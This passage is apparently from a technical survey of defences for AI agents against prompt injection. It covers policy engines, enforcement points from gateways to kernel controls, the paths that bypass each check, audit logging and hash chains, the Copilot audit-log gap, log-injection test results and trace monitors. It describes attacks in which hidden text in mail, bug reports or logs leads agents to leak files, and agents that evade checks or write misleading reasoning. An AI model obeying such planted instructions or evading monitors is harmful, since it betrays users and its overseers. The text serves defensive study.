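FIDES has come closest. Microsoft added it to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, in May 2026, and Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes it as experimental. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, also has an experimental version, which users must switch on and which covers only some tools. GitHub's server for connecting agents to code repositories can now label files and issues as trusted or untrusted, and Microsoft says GitHub's agentic workflows make similar choices. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK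 and the coding agent OpenHands themselves, as an experiment.

### Harmful actions within the agent's permissions

A policy engine can't stop an attack that needs only permitted actions. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who persuades a shopping agent to prefer one of several valid products, where every tool call is one the user might have wanted. An attacker can also make an email assistant leave an urgent message out of its summary, which involves no forbidden call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that where outgoing mail is permitted, an injected prompt can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible-looking email.

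Tracking data stops the last of these attacks if the labels are right, because the engine checks who may read the contents no matter how plausible the email looks. FIDES could also require every argument of a call to be trusted, which would protect the manager's summary from tampering, but then the assistant could not send any summary of outside mail. Shi and colleagues rely on the model to resist attacks that change only what an agent writes.

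### Rules are hard to write

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its rules, and that people make errors when they write rules by hand. Labels have the same problem, because a developer who adds a new tool server to Microsoft's experimental gateway has to describe each tool's output, write a function that assigns the labels, and write or choose a policy. In the Agent Framework, a tool that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, which is the opposite of default-deny. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should change this.

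Having a language model write the rules saves most of the labour, and Progent kept attack success on AgentDojo below 5% with every policy-writing model that Shi and colleagues tried. Companies can also test rules before enforcing them. Prismor, a free tool that checks coding agents' actions, starts by only recording what it would have blocked. Stricter policies can cause much more friction. According to Help Net Security's *Prismor* (2026), the project gives one of its ready-made policies 31% for coverage and 9% for friction, and gives the strictest 100% and 90%.

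Rules that apply to one call at a time also can't express every requirement. A security team might want an agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer, and to close every incident ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's whole plan against such requirements before the plan runs. Their checker caught all seven unsafe plans they tested, while a simplified CaMeL caught one, but they chose most of the seven to be plans that CaMeL couldn't catch.

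A company can at least change written rules quickly. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central policy engine that governs user confirmations, the removal of suspicious links and the order in which Gemini may use its tools. When someone reports a new attack, Google can add a rule or a text pattern through a configuration update faster than it can retrain a classifier or a model. Google is describing its own product's defences and does not say how many attacks these fixes have stopped. A pattern written for one attack may also miss the next version of it, as Red Hat's patterns did. A rule about which tools may follow one another should last longer, because rewording an attack does not get around it.

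### People who approve without reading

A policy engine can ask a person to decide cases that its rules can't settle, but this works only if the person considers each request. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop reading them. Microsoft says approvals scale poorly and make people less vigilant, although it gives no figures for how often people approve a harmful action. Microsoft also has an interest in the argument because it develops an alternative to human approval.

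The usual response is to ask users for approval less often and explain each request more. An engine that tracks data can let the assistant write to anyone already entitled to the information and ask only when a message would reveal something new. Microsoft suggests that the request show where the untrusted data came from and who would receive the information. Progent's careless-user test is mildly reassuring, since attacks succeeded only 1.0% of the time even when every expansion of permissions was approved. But those attacks were not designed to manipulate the approval process.

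In a demonstration by Microsoft, one click by the user can make a file of passwords public. An attacker opens a public bug report with hidden instructions to read the file and post it as a comment. The model follows them and reads the file, which the rules allow. The policy engine then blocks the comment because the file is private and the comment would be public. In the setting Microsoft demonstrates, the user sees a request naming the tool and the label that caused the block, and can approve the comment. Microsoft acknowledges that these requests are still coarse and is looking for better ways to tell users why they have to decide.

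## Which actions never pass through the middleware?

A policy engine can deny a tool call only if the call reaches it. Agents also run programs, open network connections and schedule jobs, and many of these actions never reach a checkpoint. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect. By their analysis, a plain network gateway checks one of these paths, the harness's own permission system checks five, and a control in the operating-system kernel checks 13. But when they tested a real kernel control, it missed every tool call.

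### Four places for a check

An agent gateway is a server that sits between the harness and the tools and reads each request before passing it on. Many tools connect through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If the email assistant's mail tool is behind a gateway, the gateway receives the full request to forward the confidential file, including the recipient and the attachment's name, so it can apply the rule against sending such files outside the company. If the harness instead runs the mail tool as a local program, the gateway doesn't receive the request.

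The harness's permission system checks a tool call before the harness executes it, wherever the tool runs. It can read the tool's name, the arguments and the session so far. A policy engine inside the agent's process runs at nearly the same point and reads the values about to go to the tool's code. Progent, FIDES and CaMeL work at this point.

A program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. On Linux, an administrator can use eBPF to attach small programs that record or block these calls. A kernel control reads file paths, network addresses and which process started which, but it does not receive the name of the tool or the user's request. It also picks up the activity of unrelated programs on the same machine.

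A kernel-level control may be unable to distinguish emailing a confidential file to a colleague from emailing it to an attacker, since both may use an encrypted connection to the same mail server. The control also has to run on the agent's own machine, so a company that rents a hosted assistant usually can't install it.

*AgentKernel* (2026) describes the same trade-off. A check on a tool's parameters misses any programs the tool starts, while a check on system calls cannot detect whether a file write resulted from sound reasoning or a poisoned memory. Its design uses both checks, first evaluating the meaning of the tool call and then giving the kernel a list of the system calls the tool may make.

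*AgentBouncer* (2026) supplements interception in the kernel with a proxy to get more information. The kernel pauses system calls and hands them to a separate program for a decision, and the proxy decrypts web requests so that an LLM judge can read their address and contents. For other connections through the proxy, the judge receives only the destination's name and port number.

### Fifteen paths and eight designs

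Toyoda and colleagues compared eight arrangements of these controls. One has no controls. Three use a gateway, either alone, with direct network connections blocked, or with those connections blocked and local tools also routed through the gateway. The other four are the harness's permission system, that system combined with a gateway, an in-process policy engine, and a kernel control.

The table groups the 15 paths by result. The harness column covers three of the designs because the permission system, that system combined with a gateway, and the in-process engine all have the same derived coverage. "Depends" means the answer varies with how a company connects the parts.

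| Path (number of paths) | Plain gateway | Gateway, all tools routed, direct network blocked | Harness or in-process engine | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call over the web protocol HTTP (1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool call to a local tool server (2) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program started and finished within a call (1) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tool that only changes memory (1) | No | No | Yes | No |
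| Direct network connection (1) | No | Blocked | No | Yes |
| Tool that calls another tool server, or a request to a tool server that is not a tool call (2) | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Work handed to a sub-agent (1) | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Model output that takes effect without a tool call (1) | No | Depends | No | Yes |
| Direct operation by the harness's code, local helper service, lasting background process, or request from a tool server to the harness (4) | No | No | No | Yes |
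| Job left with a scheduler (1) | No | No | No | Depends |
| **Paths certainly checked** | **1** | **3** | **5** | **13** |

The last two rows list the five paths that bypass every design except the kernel control. Adding a gateway to the permission system gives a company more detail about some tool calls but closes none of these paths. A scheduled job may also bypass the kernel control, depending on which system calls that control monitors.

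The derived table is not a verdict on any particular product. Toyoda and colleagues give the Read, Write and Edit tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as an example of direct operations that escape the harness's check. But according to Anthropic's documentation, permission rules apply to Read and Edit before those tools run. The rule can at least check the requested file, even if it doesn't follow the operations the tool's code then performs.

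### Fifteen replayed actions

Toyoda and colleagues built a two-stage framework to test the analysis. The first stage uses a control's source code to predict which paths the control can check. The second runs a fixed set of actions through a real installation and records what happens.

The second stage uses no language model. The framework replays the same 15 actions through a real harness each time, so differences between runs can't come from a model's choices. The number of actions matches the number of paths only by coincidence. Seven of the actions are tool calls, and the other eight are direct network connections, program starts, file writes and attempts to read credentials.

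An eBPF sensor called Tracee records what the kernel did. The framework checks the control's own log against Tracee's record and classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. "Prevented" means something outside the policy, such as a network block, stopped the action. Before each run, the framework tries one action that the policy must deny. The run starts only if the control denies the action and logs the denial, because a control that was still starting up would otherwise appear to have been bypassed.

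| Control tested | Seven tool calls | Eight other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gateway | HTTP calls checked, local calls missed | All missed |
| Gateway with direct network blocked | HTTP calls checked, local calls missed | Two network actions prevented, six missed |
| The same gateway with local tools routed through it | All checked | Two network actions prevented, six missed |
| Permission system, with or without a gateway, or in-process engine | All checked | All missed |
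| ActPlane, a policy engine in the Linux kernel | All missed | Seven checked, one missed |

Enforcement in the kernel should in principle cover tool calls, because a call to another process or server has to pass through the kernel. ActPlane missed all seven tool calls because it had not attached a program to the points they crossed. It checked seven of the eight other actions, allowing six and killing one, a program start. It did not check the eighth, a network message sent by a protocol that ActPlane was already known not to cover. ActPlane also failed to load on two other versions of the Linux kernel that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

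The harness controls failed on almost exactly the actions that ActPlane checked, and vice versa. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although nobody ran that combination. Toyoda and colleagues therefore recommend pairing the two positions.

Deployed products mostly use the narrower positions. Gateways are the largest group among the products Toyoda and colleagues classified, and ActPlane was the only usable control they found for the kernel test.

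The runs covered only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, local tool calls over one kind of channel, direct operations and direct network connections. The rest of the derived table, including every "depends" entry, comes from analysis rather than runs. Toyoda and colleagues drew up the list of paths in discussion with two AI models, and there is no proof that it is complete. The results for the four tested paths look solid, because the plain gateway gave the same counts with a second harness and five of the designs gave the same counts on two types of processor.

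Measuring coverage this way can correct a vendor's or researcher's own estimate. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a tool gateway built into an experimental operating system, withdraws an earlier claim that all 123 paths went through the gateway. A new count found 59 paths, and the system checked 43 of them.

### Why coverage has gaps

Developers often install checks by wrapping each tool's function in code that checks for permission first. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) points out that if a developer forgets to wrap one tool, its actions run anyway, with no error to reveal the mistake. It proposes having the operating system send all of the tool process's network traffic through the checkpoint. That covers emails and payments, which have to cross the network, but changes to local files need separate controls.

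Claude Code enforces policy in two places. Its permission rules apply to tools before they run. Its sandbox, which is off by default, uses the operating system to limit the files and network sites that shell commands and the programs they start can reach. These limits apply even if an approved command does more than its name suggests.

The agent's built-in file and web tools and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox. A sandbox rule that makes a folder unreadable therefore does not stop the built-in Read tool, which needs its own permission rule. For a single boundary around everything, Anthropic advises running the whole program in a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system).

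### A checked action can still be a harmful one

In the guardscope results, "checked" means only that an action crossed a place where a control could decide on it, and the control may still decide wrongly. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit supplied the gateway for most of the gateway tests. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* explains that the toolkit does not connect individually permitted actions, so if the policy lets an agent read a database and post to a chat channel, the agent can post the customer list in public. The toolkit also allows every action if no policy is loaded, and its dashboard may still describe the agent as "governed".

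Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in which a working checkpoint allowed a harmful action. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine whose outgoing traffic passed through a proxy with a list of approved sites. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a user's file could make the agent upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy checked the destination and allowed the upload, because Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers to work.

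Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that reads requests to its servers and accepts only those carrying the session's own credentials. The requests had already passed through the first proxy, but it read too little of each one. Claude Code's sandbox proxy also allows or blocks traffic based on the site's name and, by default, does not decrypt it.

### How well can a kernel control enforce rules?

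The guardscope test shows that ActPlane can kill a program, but one denial doesn't show how well it enforces a policy. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested their system on rules that software projects give to coding agents, such as running the tests before committing a change. ActPlane labels processes, files and network connections, and passes the labels on when one affects another. If a process reads a file of secrets and then tries to connect to an outside server, a rule can block the connection.

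The same rule could be too crude for the email assistant. If it blocked the process that read the confidential file from contacting the mail server, it would stop messages to colleagues as well as to the attacker.

Zheng and colleagues generated 190 short agent sessions from 38 rules. Each rule had two sessions that obeyed it and three that broke it: one directly through a tool call, one through a script, and one through a file that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three systems that work on tool calls, including FIDES, detected between 34% and 40%. They detected about as many direct violations as ActPlane but almost none of the ones behind harmless-looking files, because the forbidden action happened inside a program that the tool call had started.

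ActPlane also wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 sessions that obeyed the rules, compared with 24 to 28 for the other three. Most of these errors came from rules that were too broad. A language model had translated the rules from plain English. When it revised the rules that had missed a violation, detection rose to 94.7%, but this figure is inflated because the model saw the missed sessions before the rerun.

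ActPlane returns an explanation of the broken rule with each block. Agents that received this explanation complied after 97.7% of detected violations, compared with 31.4% when they received only a generic error. These agents were cooperative, so an agent under an attacker's influence might behave differently.

A second test used 361 office and personal-assistant tasks with unsafe requests, such as leaking passwords. Without ActPlane, 106 ended in harm, and ActPlane prevented 78 of those. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The model that wrote the rules had first read each task's harmful request, which would not be possible with an instruction hidden in an email that has yet to arrive. The 28 failures involved harmful chat messages, harmful text inside files, and changes made within another service, where ActPlane had no hook.

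The main obstacle to enforcing rules in the kernel is that many of them depend on things a kernel control doesn't read. Zheng and colleagues found 1,361 rules in the instruction files of 64 projects and judged that the kernel could enforce 45% of them. Another 38% depended on what a file contained, and 17% on the agent's reasoning or style. Speed is a smaller obstacle. ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a replayed agent session and at most 8.4% to a much heavier job, compiling the Linux kernel.

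### Joining kernel events to the model's text

A kernel record may show that a program read a password file and contacted an unfamiliar server, but not whether the user asked for that. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to fill this gap by also recording the agent's conversation with its model. It copies the text at the point where the agent's program encrypts or decrypts it, so the developer doesn't need to change the agent.

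It then links the two records by following which processes descend from the agent, looking for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and matching file names, web addresses and commands in the response against those in the system calls. Finally, a second language model reads the combined trace and judges whether the agent's actions fit its task.

Zheng and colleagues tried one injection, on a coding agent that had to download and build a program. The project's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and the second model gave the trace a high attack score. One success is weak evidence of the detection rate, and they did not test for false alarms.

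AgentSight increased the agent's running time on three coding jobs by 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%, an average of 2.9% over three runs of each. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, independently measured the slowdown on similar jobs and got 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, also an average of 2.9%.

Bao and colleagues object that AgentSight loses track of delayed actions. An agent can give the computer's scheduler a job to run an hour later. By then the half-second window has closed, and the job runs as a process that does not descend from the agent. Scheduled jobs are one of the five paths that bypass the gateway and the harness. Bao and colleagues built AgentLoupe, which labels each exchange with the model and attaches the label to the files and connections that result. When the scheduler later opens a labelled file, the label links that action to the original request.

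AgentLoupe traced such a job correctly, and also traced a command to an instruction that an earlier session had left in a project file. It slowed the agent by 4.5% to 8%. Bao and colleagues did not run AgentSight on these two cases, so the claim that it would fail on them is inferred from its design, though the inference is convincing. They also did not measure how often AgentLoupe makes a false link or misses a true one. Labels can spread from file to file until they mark a lot of harmless activity, much as FIDES's labels can block ordinary work.

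Tracking files and processes without the model's text adds less overhead. With an overhead of 0.2% to 3.5%, *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed a chain of events that ran through a file and did not appear in the application's own trace. It does not infer what the user or the model intended, so an investigator would still need the conversation to judge whether the chain was an attack.

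These tools also depend on access that a company may not have. According to eunomia-bpf's project page for *AgentSight*, live capture needs administrator rights on Linux, and the saved data can include prompts and responses that the company must protect. AgentSight cannot trace the coding editor Cursor through eBPF, so it reads the session files on the user's machine. It therefore relies on the agent's own records, which tracing from the kernel was meant to avoid.

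Isolating an agent can also hide its actions from monitoring software. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why their software could not monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that confined the agent also kept that software out. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

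## What should be logged, and can the log be trusted?

An investigator can trace an injection to its source only if the log contains the text the model read. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, leaves that text out unless a developer chooses to include it. Logs can also have unnoticed gaps. Until August 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot could sometimes read a company's files without leaving a record in the audit log.

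### The fields an investigator needs

Zhang and colleagues go through the eight stages of an application's traffic and list what to record for each type of attack. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) instead sorts records into three kinds. Operational records cover the functions an agent runs, cognitive records cover its exchanges with the model, and contextual records cover its traffic with outside systems such as websites and databases. The table combines the two schemes and adds the policy engine's decisions.

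| Stage | What to record | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user submits a request | Exact text, user's identity, session | Operational |
| 2. The harness looks up tools | Each tool's name, description and version | Contextual |
| 3. The harness sends the prompt, with any documents it found | The whole prompt and the model's name; each document's identifier, source, author, last change and a hash of the passage used | Cognitive for the prompt, contextual for the documents |
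| 4. The model plans | Its full output, including proposed tool calls | Cognitive |
| 5. The harness runs the tools | Arguments, results, errors, the account used, the policy engine's decision | Operational and contextual |
| 6. The harness sends a new prompt | The whole prompt, showing where each tool result sits | Cognitive |
| 7. The model writes its final answer | The answer before any filtering | Cognitive |
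| 8. The harness delivers the answer | The answer the user received | Operational |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and changing one letter of the text changes the hash. If an attacker edits a shared document after the attack, the stored hash no longer matches, so the investigator knows the document has changed. But the investigator can't recover the original text from the hash, so the log needs the passage itself, or a pointer to a copy the attacker can't alter.

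Zhang and colleagues include the position of each tool result in the log because they argue that models are more likely to follow text near the end of a prompt. They would also record every change to an agent's long-term memory, with its author and a hash of the content, and which memories the agent used for each answer. Otherwise, if an attacker planted an instruction in March and it caused a leak in May, the May log might show the instruction but not where it came from.

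A log's usefulness can depend on small details. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested a monitor on recorded office tasks. Its first stage, a set of rules that selects actions for closer inspection, missed the decisive browser click in two harmful runs. The recordings identified each click by the page element's number, without the text on the button or link.

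The records also need identifiers that link them, because an assistant that serves hundreds of employees runs many tasks at once, and a timestamp alone won't show which task an event belongs to. Every AgentTrace record has its own identifier, a timestamp, a trace identifier shared by the whole run, and a span identifier for the step. Steps can be nested, so a web request appears within the tool call that made it.

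AgentTrace creates its operational records by wrapping the agent's functions. The wrapper writes one record when a function starts and another when it finishes or fails. The records summarize the arguments and results and do not include the full text. This keeps the log small and is often enough for finding an ordinary bug, but a summary of a long email could easily omit the one sentence that mattered. AlSayyad and colleagues do not test whether their records are enough to explain an attack.

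### The email assistant's incident as a log

Here is how the theft of the confidential file might look in a complete log. The details are invented, and in this version the company has no rule against sending confidential files to outside addresses.

| No. | Time | Follows | Written by | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:58:01 | – | Harness | Worker 114 asks for a summary of the morning's messages |
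| 2 | 08:58:03 | 1 | Harness | Model input in full. Output: a call to read today's mail |
| 3 | 08:58:04 | 2 | Mail server | Returns six messages, in full. Message M4 comes from an outside address |
| 4 | 08:58:09 | 3 | Harness | Model input in full, including M4. Output: a call to open file F31 |
| 5 | 08:58:10 | 4 | File store | Opens F31, labelled confidential, for worker 114 |
| 6 | 08:58:14 | 5 | Harness | Model input in full, including F31. Output: a call to send F31 to an outside address |
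| 7 | 08:58:14 | 6 | Policy engine | Allows the call under policy version 3, which permits mail to any address |
| 8 | 08:58:15 | 7 | Mail server | Sends F31 to that address |
| 9 | 08:58:20 | 8 | Harness | Model input in full. Output: a summary of six messages, shown to worker 114 |

The investigator works back from record 8 to the model input in record 4 and finds M4, which contains a request for whoever is processing the mail to forward that file. M4 came from the same address that received the file. To be more certain, the investigator could run the model several times on the stored input, with and without M4, and check whether the output still includes a request for the file.

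Suppose record 3 contained only "six messages returned" and the log omitted the model's inputs. The worker asked for a summary, and within fourteen seconds the assistant had opened a confidential file and sent it to a stranger. An injection would explain this, but so might a mistake by the model. Searching the mailbox for the stranger's address would find M4 if it were still there. If someone had deleted M4, perhaps the assistant itself on the attacker's instructions, the cause would remain unknown even though the log listed every action correctly.

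Without record 7, the investigator would know what caused the theft but not why the policy engine allowed it. Without record 8, the investigator would know that the model proposed sending the file but not whether the file left the company.

### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry divides a run into spans, each a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for a call to a model and how strongly the standard asks for each. As of April 2026, the main ones were these:

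| Level | Fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, provider |
| Required when available or relevant | Model requested, conversation identifier, type of error |
| Recommended | Token counts, response identifier, reason the model stopped, settings such as temperature |
| Opt-in | Messages sent to the model, its replies, system instructions, tool definitions |

For document searches, both the query and the list of retrieved documents are opt-in. Each listed document should have at least an identifier and a relevance score. A hash and the date of the last change aren't required.

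With these defaults, the model-call spans for the email assistant's run would show four calls to a particular model and the number of tokens in each. They would not contain M4 or the model's request to send the file. Even if a developer turns on message capture, the log can miss the attacker's instruction, because the conventions let logging software truncate long messages and an attacker can put the instruction at the end of one.

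Recording messages only when a developer opts in protects privacy, because the messages are likely to contain personal data, as OpenTelemetry warns. This default also suits most developers who trace model calls, since they are looking for slow or expensive ones. But it is wrong for an agent that reads mail from strangers, and it conflicts with David C's advice to consider recording the model's full input and output.

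OpenTelemetry's conventions are still at the "Development" stage and now have their own repository. As of August 2026, content capture was still opt-in, according to TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI applications.

### Who writes the log and where it is kept

The model should not write the log. If it records its own actions through a tool, an injected instruction could lead it to skip an entry or write a false one. Such a tool can also be used to steal data. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) cites an earlier attack, Log-To-Leak, that made agents send private information out through their logging tools.

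In the log above, the mail server records sending the file and the file store records opening it, so those entries don't depend on anything the model writes. The model's reasoning is worth keeping too, but only as evidence of what the model wrote. Zhang, Yang and Xu point out that a compromised agent may record misleading reasoning to hide what it is doing.

An append-only log accepts new records but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. It also has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. AgentTrace's wrappers run inside the agent's own program and add records to local files, and they can also export the records. An agent that can run shell commands might be able to edit those files. Zhang, Yang and Xu use AgentTrace's three kinds of record but store them in a separate environment, to which agents can send records but where they can't read or change them afterwards. They assume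 that this isolation holds but do not test it.

A hash chain makes changes detectable. If rᵢ is the i-th record, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text, then the hash stored with each record is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ).

Each hash depends on all the records before it. If an intruder altered record 3 in the example, the correct hashes for records 3 to 9 would change. The intruder could recalculate them, but the last one would not match a copy the company had kept elsewhere.

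A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the events an application sent with those the log received, which would expose records lost on the way. If the application never created a record, the company needs an independent source, such as the mail server's own log. Toyoda and colleagues used a kernel sensor this way to check the logs of the controls they tested.

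Companies also have to decide what happens when logging fails. AgentTrace lets the agent continue when a log write fails, which is sensible for a debugging tool. For a call that sends files outside the company, it is safer to hold the call until the log stores the record, but this also blocks legitimate calls whenever the log is unavailable.

### The file reads missing from Copilot's audit log

*Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* is a first-hand account by a researcher at Pistachio, a company that sells security training and monitoring. When an employee asked Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log normally recorded that Copilot had opened the file on the employee's behalf. On 4 July 2025, while testing a product that relied on the log, the researcher noticed by chance that the log sometimes had no record of the file.

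Whether the record appeared depended on how Copilot presented its answer, which a user could influence by how they worded the request. This worked on any file, including those the user had never opened through Copilot. An employee about to join a competitor could have read company files this way without leaving a record.

Append-only storage would not have helped, because the missing records never reached the log. The pattern suggests that Copilot's software created the record from the finished answer rather than when it opened the file, although Pistachio does not establish the cause. If that is right, an injected instruction might have suppressed a record just as a user's request did, but Pistachio reports only requests typed by a user.

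Pistachio later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the problem a year earlier. Microsoft told Pistachio's researcher that it would release a full fix on 17 August 2025. On 22 August, Tony Redmond reported in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) that the records now included details of the SharePoint files Copilot had used. Redmond describes the fault as missing file data in Copilot's records, which sounds milder than Pistachio's description of an empty log.

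The two sides disagreed about whether customers needed to know. According to Pistachio, Microsoft declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a vulnerability, first because customers had nothing to install and then because it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". On a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to disclose the problem. EchoLeak, which Microsoft rated as very severe, also required nothing from customers, but it does have a public record.

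Pistachio objects that the fix leaves old logs incomplete, and that hospitals, other regulated companies and courts rely on those logs to establish who read what. This account of the exchange comes only from Pistachio, which has products to sell, but the objection is a good one. A company investigating a leak from that spring could have cleared an employee because the log was empty, with no reason to doubt the result.

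### Sensitive text in the log

A log complete enough to explain the theft also contains the confidential file, because the model received the file's text. An administrator who isn't allowed to open the file can then read it in the log. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel-booking agent that books a flight correctly while its logging software saves the customer's card number and security code in plain text.

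They recommend measuring the share of sensitive fields that the software masks before it stores a record, and investigating at once if that share falls. They also recommend logging access to the logs, since an insider who repeatedly looks up one person's records may be misusing them.

However, masking can destroy evidence. A filter that replaced every email address with the same tag would remove the match between M4's sender and the file's recipient. Replacing each address with its own consistent code would hide the address but keep the match.

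A company can also store the text separately from the rest of the log. TrueFoundry describes a newer OpenTelemetry record that carries prompts and answers separately from the main trace, though not every programming language supports it yet. The company could then restrict access to the text and delete it sooner than the identifiers, hashes and policy decisions.

### Logs that mislead the agents reading them

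Companies use agents that read logs to investigate faults in their cloud systems. An outsider can often get text into a log without breaking in, because many applications copy the input that caused an error into the error record. The agent may then treat the outsider's text as advice on how to fix the fault.

In April 2026, Shah tested eight models on 32 realistic logs with planted commands and ten harmless logs, running each log five times. The test software intercepted the commands so that none ran. Shah counted an attack as successful if the model's first dangerous command matched the attacker's word for word.

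| Model | Attacker's command, when the agent may make fixes | Attacker's command, when told only to report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Telling the agent not to carry out fixes was therefore enough for most models, but not for Llama. Outside filters caught almost none of the 32 attacks. Microsoft's and ProtectAI's caught one each, and Google's caught none. ProtectAI's also flagged a harmless log, and Amazon's did not inspect tool results. The same filters recognised the attacks when Shah removed the surrounding log text, so the timestamps and service names apparently made the commands look routine. Liu's detectors were similarly sensitive to the form of their input.

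Spotting an attack did not always keep a model from running dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the injection in 72% of trials and never ran the attacker's command, but in 19% it ran a different dangerous command. It ran none on the harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. Llama ran dangerous commands on 44% of the harmless logs, which makes it a poor choice for this job even without an attacker.

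Newer models have replaced most of those tested, and they may resist the attacks better. Shah also wrote all the attacks by hand, used unvalidated text patterns to decide which commands were dangerous, and tested no commercial debugging agent. The filters' failure is the more worrying result, because it doesn't depend on which model reads the log.

Shah recommends giving such agents only the tools they need, asking a person before any change, and checking each command against a policy. An agent that can only read can't carry out a planted command, but the planted text could still lead it to a wrong conclusion. A model that monitors traces runs the same risk, as does an LLM judge that filters input. The email assistant's log has to include M4 for an investigator to find the cause, so a model monitoring that log would read M4 too.

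### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require logging for high-risk systems, but as of December 2026 the requirement does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, which already fall under EU safety law.

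Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The recruiter's system that scores CVs would fall under Annex III, but an ordinary email assistant probably would not. The Act will therefore not require this kind of logging for many agents.

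The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the organisation using the system. The article sets minimum contents only for certain biometric identification systems: when someone used the system, which database it searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. It doesn't mention prompts, tool calls or retrieved documents, so the recruiter and its supplier would have to work out which events matter.

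*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual technical logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls will not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI systems work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles or poor oversight, which such logs don't capture. For the recruiter, a fuller log might record whether anyone read the CV before accepting its score.

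The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, sets the same minimum for providers. Six months is short for some investigations. At least a year passed between the first disclosure of Copilot's logging flaw and the fix, so a company that deleted its logs after six months could not have reviewed the whole period.

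## Can a monitor reading the trace spot an attack that the filters missed?

In tests, monitors that read an agent's trace have stopped between about 70% and nearly all of the injections that the agent's model had obeyed. But most of these tests replayed well-known attacks on older models, and the lowest figure comes from one of the few tests on a recent model.

### What a trace adds

An input filter usually receives a single email or tool result. A monitor that reads the trace also receives the office worker's request, the order of events and the tool calls that followed. Each step may look normal on its own, because the assistant opens files, reads outside mail and sends messages every day. But a request for a summary gives the assistant no reason to send the confidential file to a stranger who has just written in.

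The monitor may also need facts from outside the trace. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) point out in *DriftNet* that forwarding a document can be routine or theft depending on whether the user knows the recipient, and that the text of the step does not show this. They therefore also give their monitor the user's contact list.

They label each step of a trace as harmless, as the point where an injection entered, as hijacked, or as a failed injection, where the agent read the attacker's text but did not follow it. An input filter that flags the email doesn't show the company whether the assistant obeyed. In some of their traces, the agent serves the attacker for a step or two and then returns to the user's task. In others, it takes several harmless steps before acting on the injection.

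### Rules over sequences of events

The monitor that uses the least computation tests each pending action against written rules. In the design by Zhang, Yang and Xu, a single-event rule checks only the pending action, for instance whether a shell command contains a certain pattern. A sequence rule applies when the pending action meets one condition and an earlier record in the same trace meets another. One of their examples is an outgoing transfer after sensitive data has entered the agent's context.

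For the email assistant, a rule could flag any message to an outside address once the assistant has opened a confidential file. This would catch text pasted into a message, which the policy engine's rule about attachments missed. But it would also flag more legitimate mail, and would miss the theft if nobody had labelled the file confidential. Because rules cover only the patterns someone anticipated, Zhang, Yang and Xu treat a match as a reason to look more closely and leave the verdict to a language model.

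### Comparison with normal behaviour

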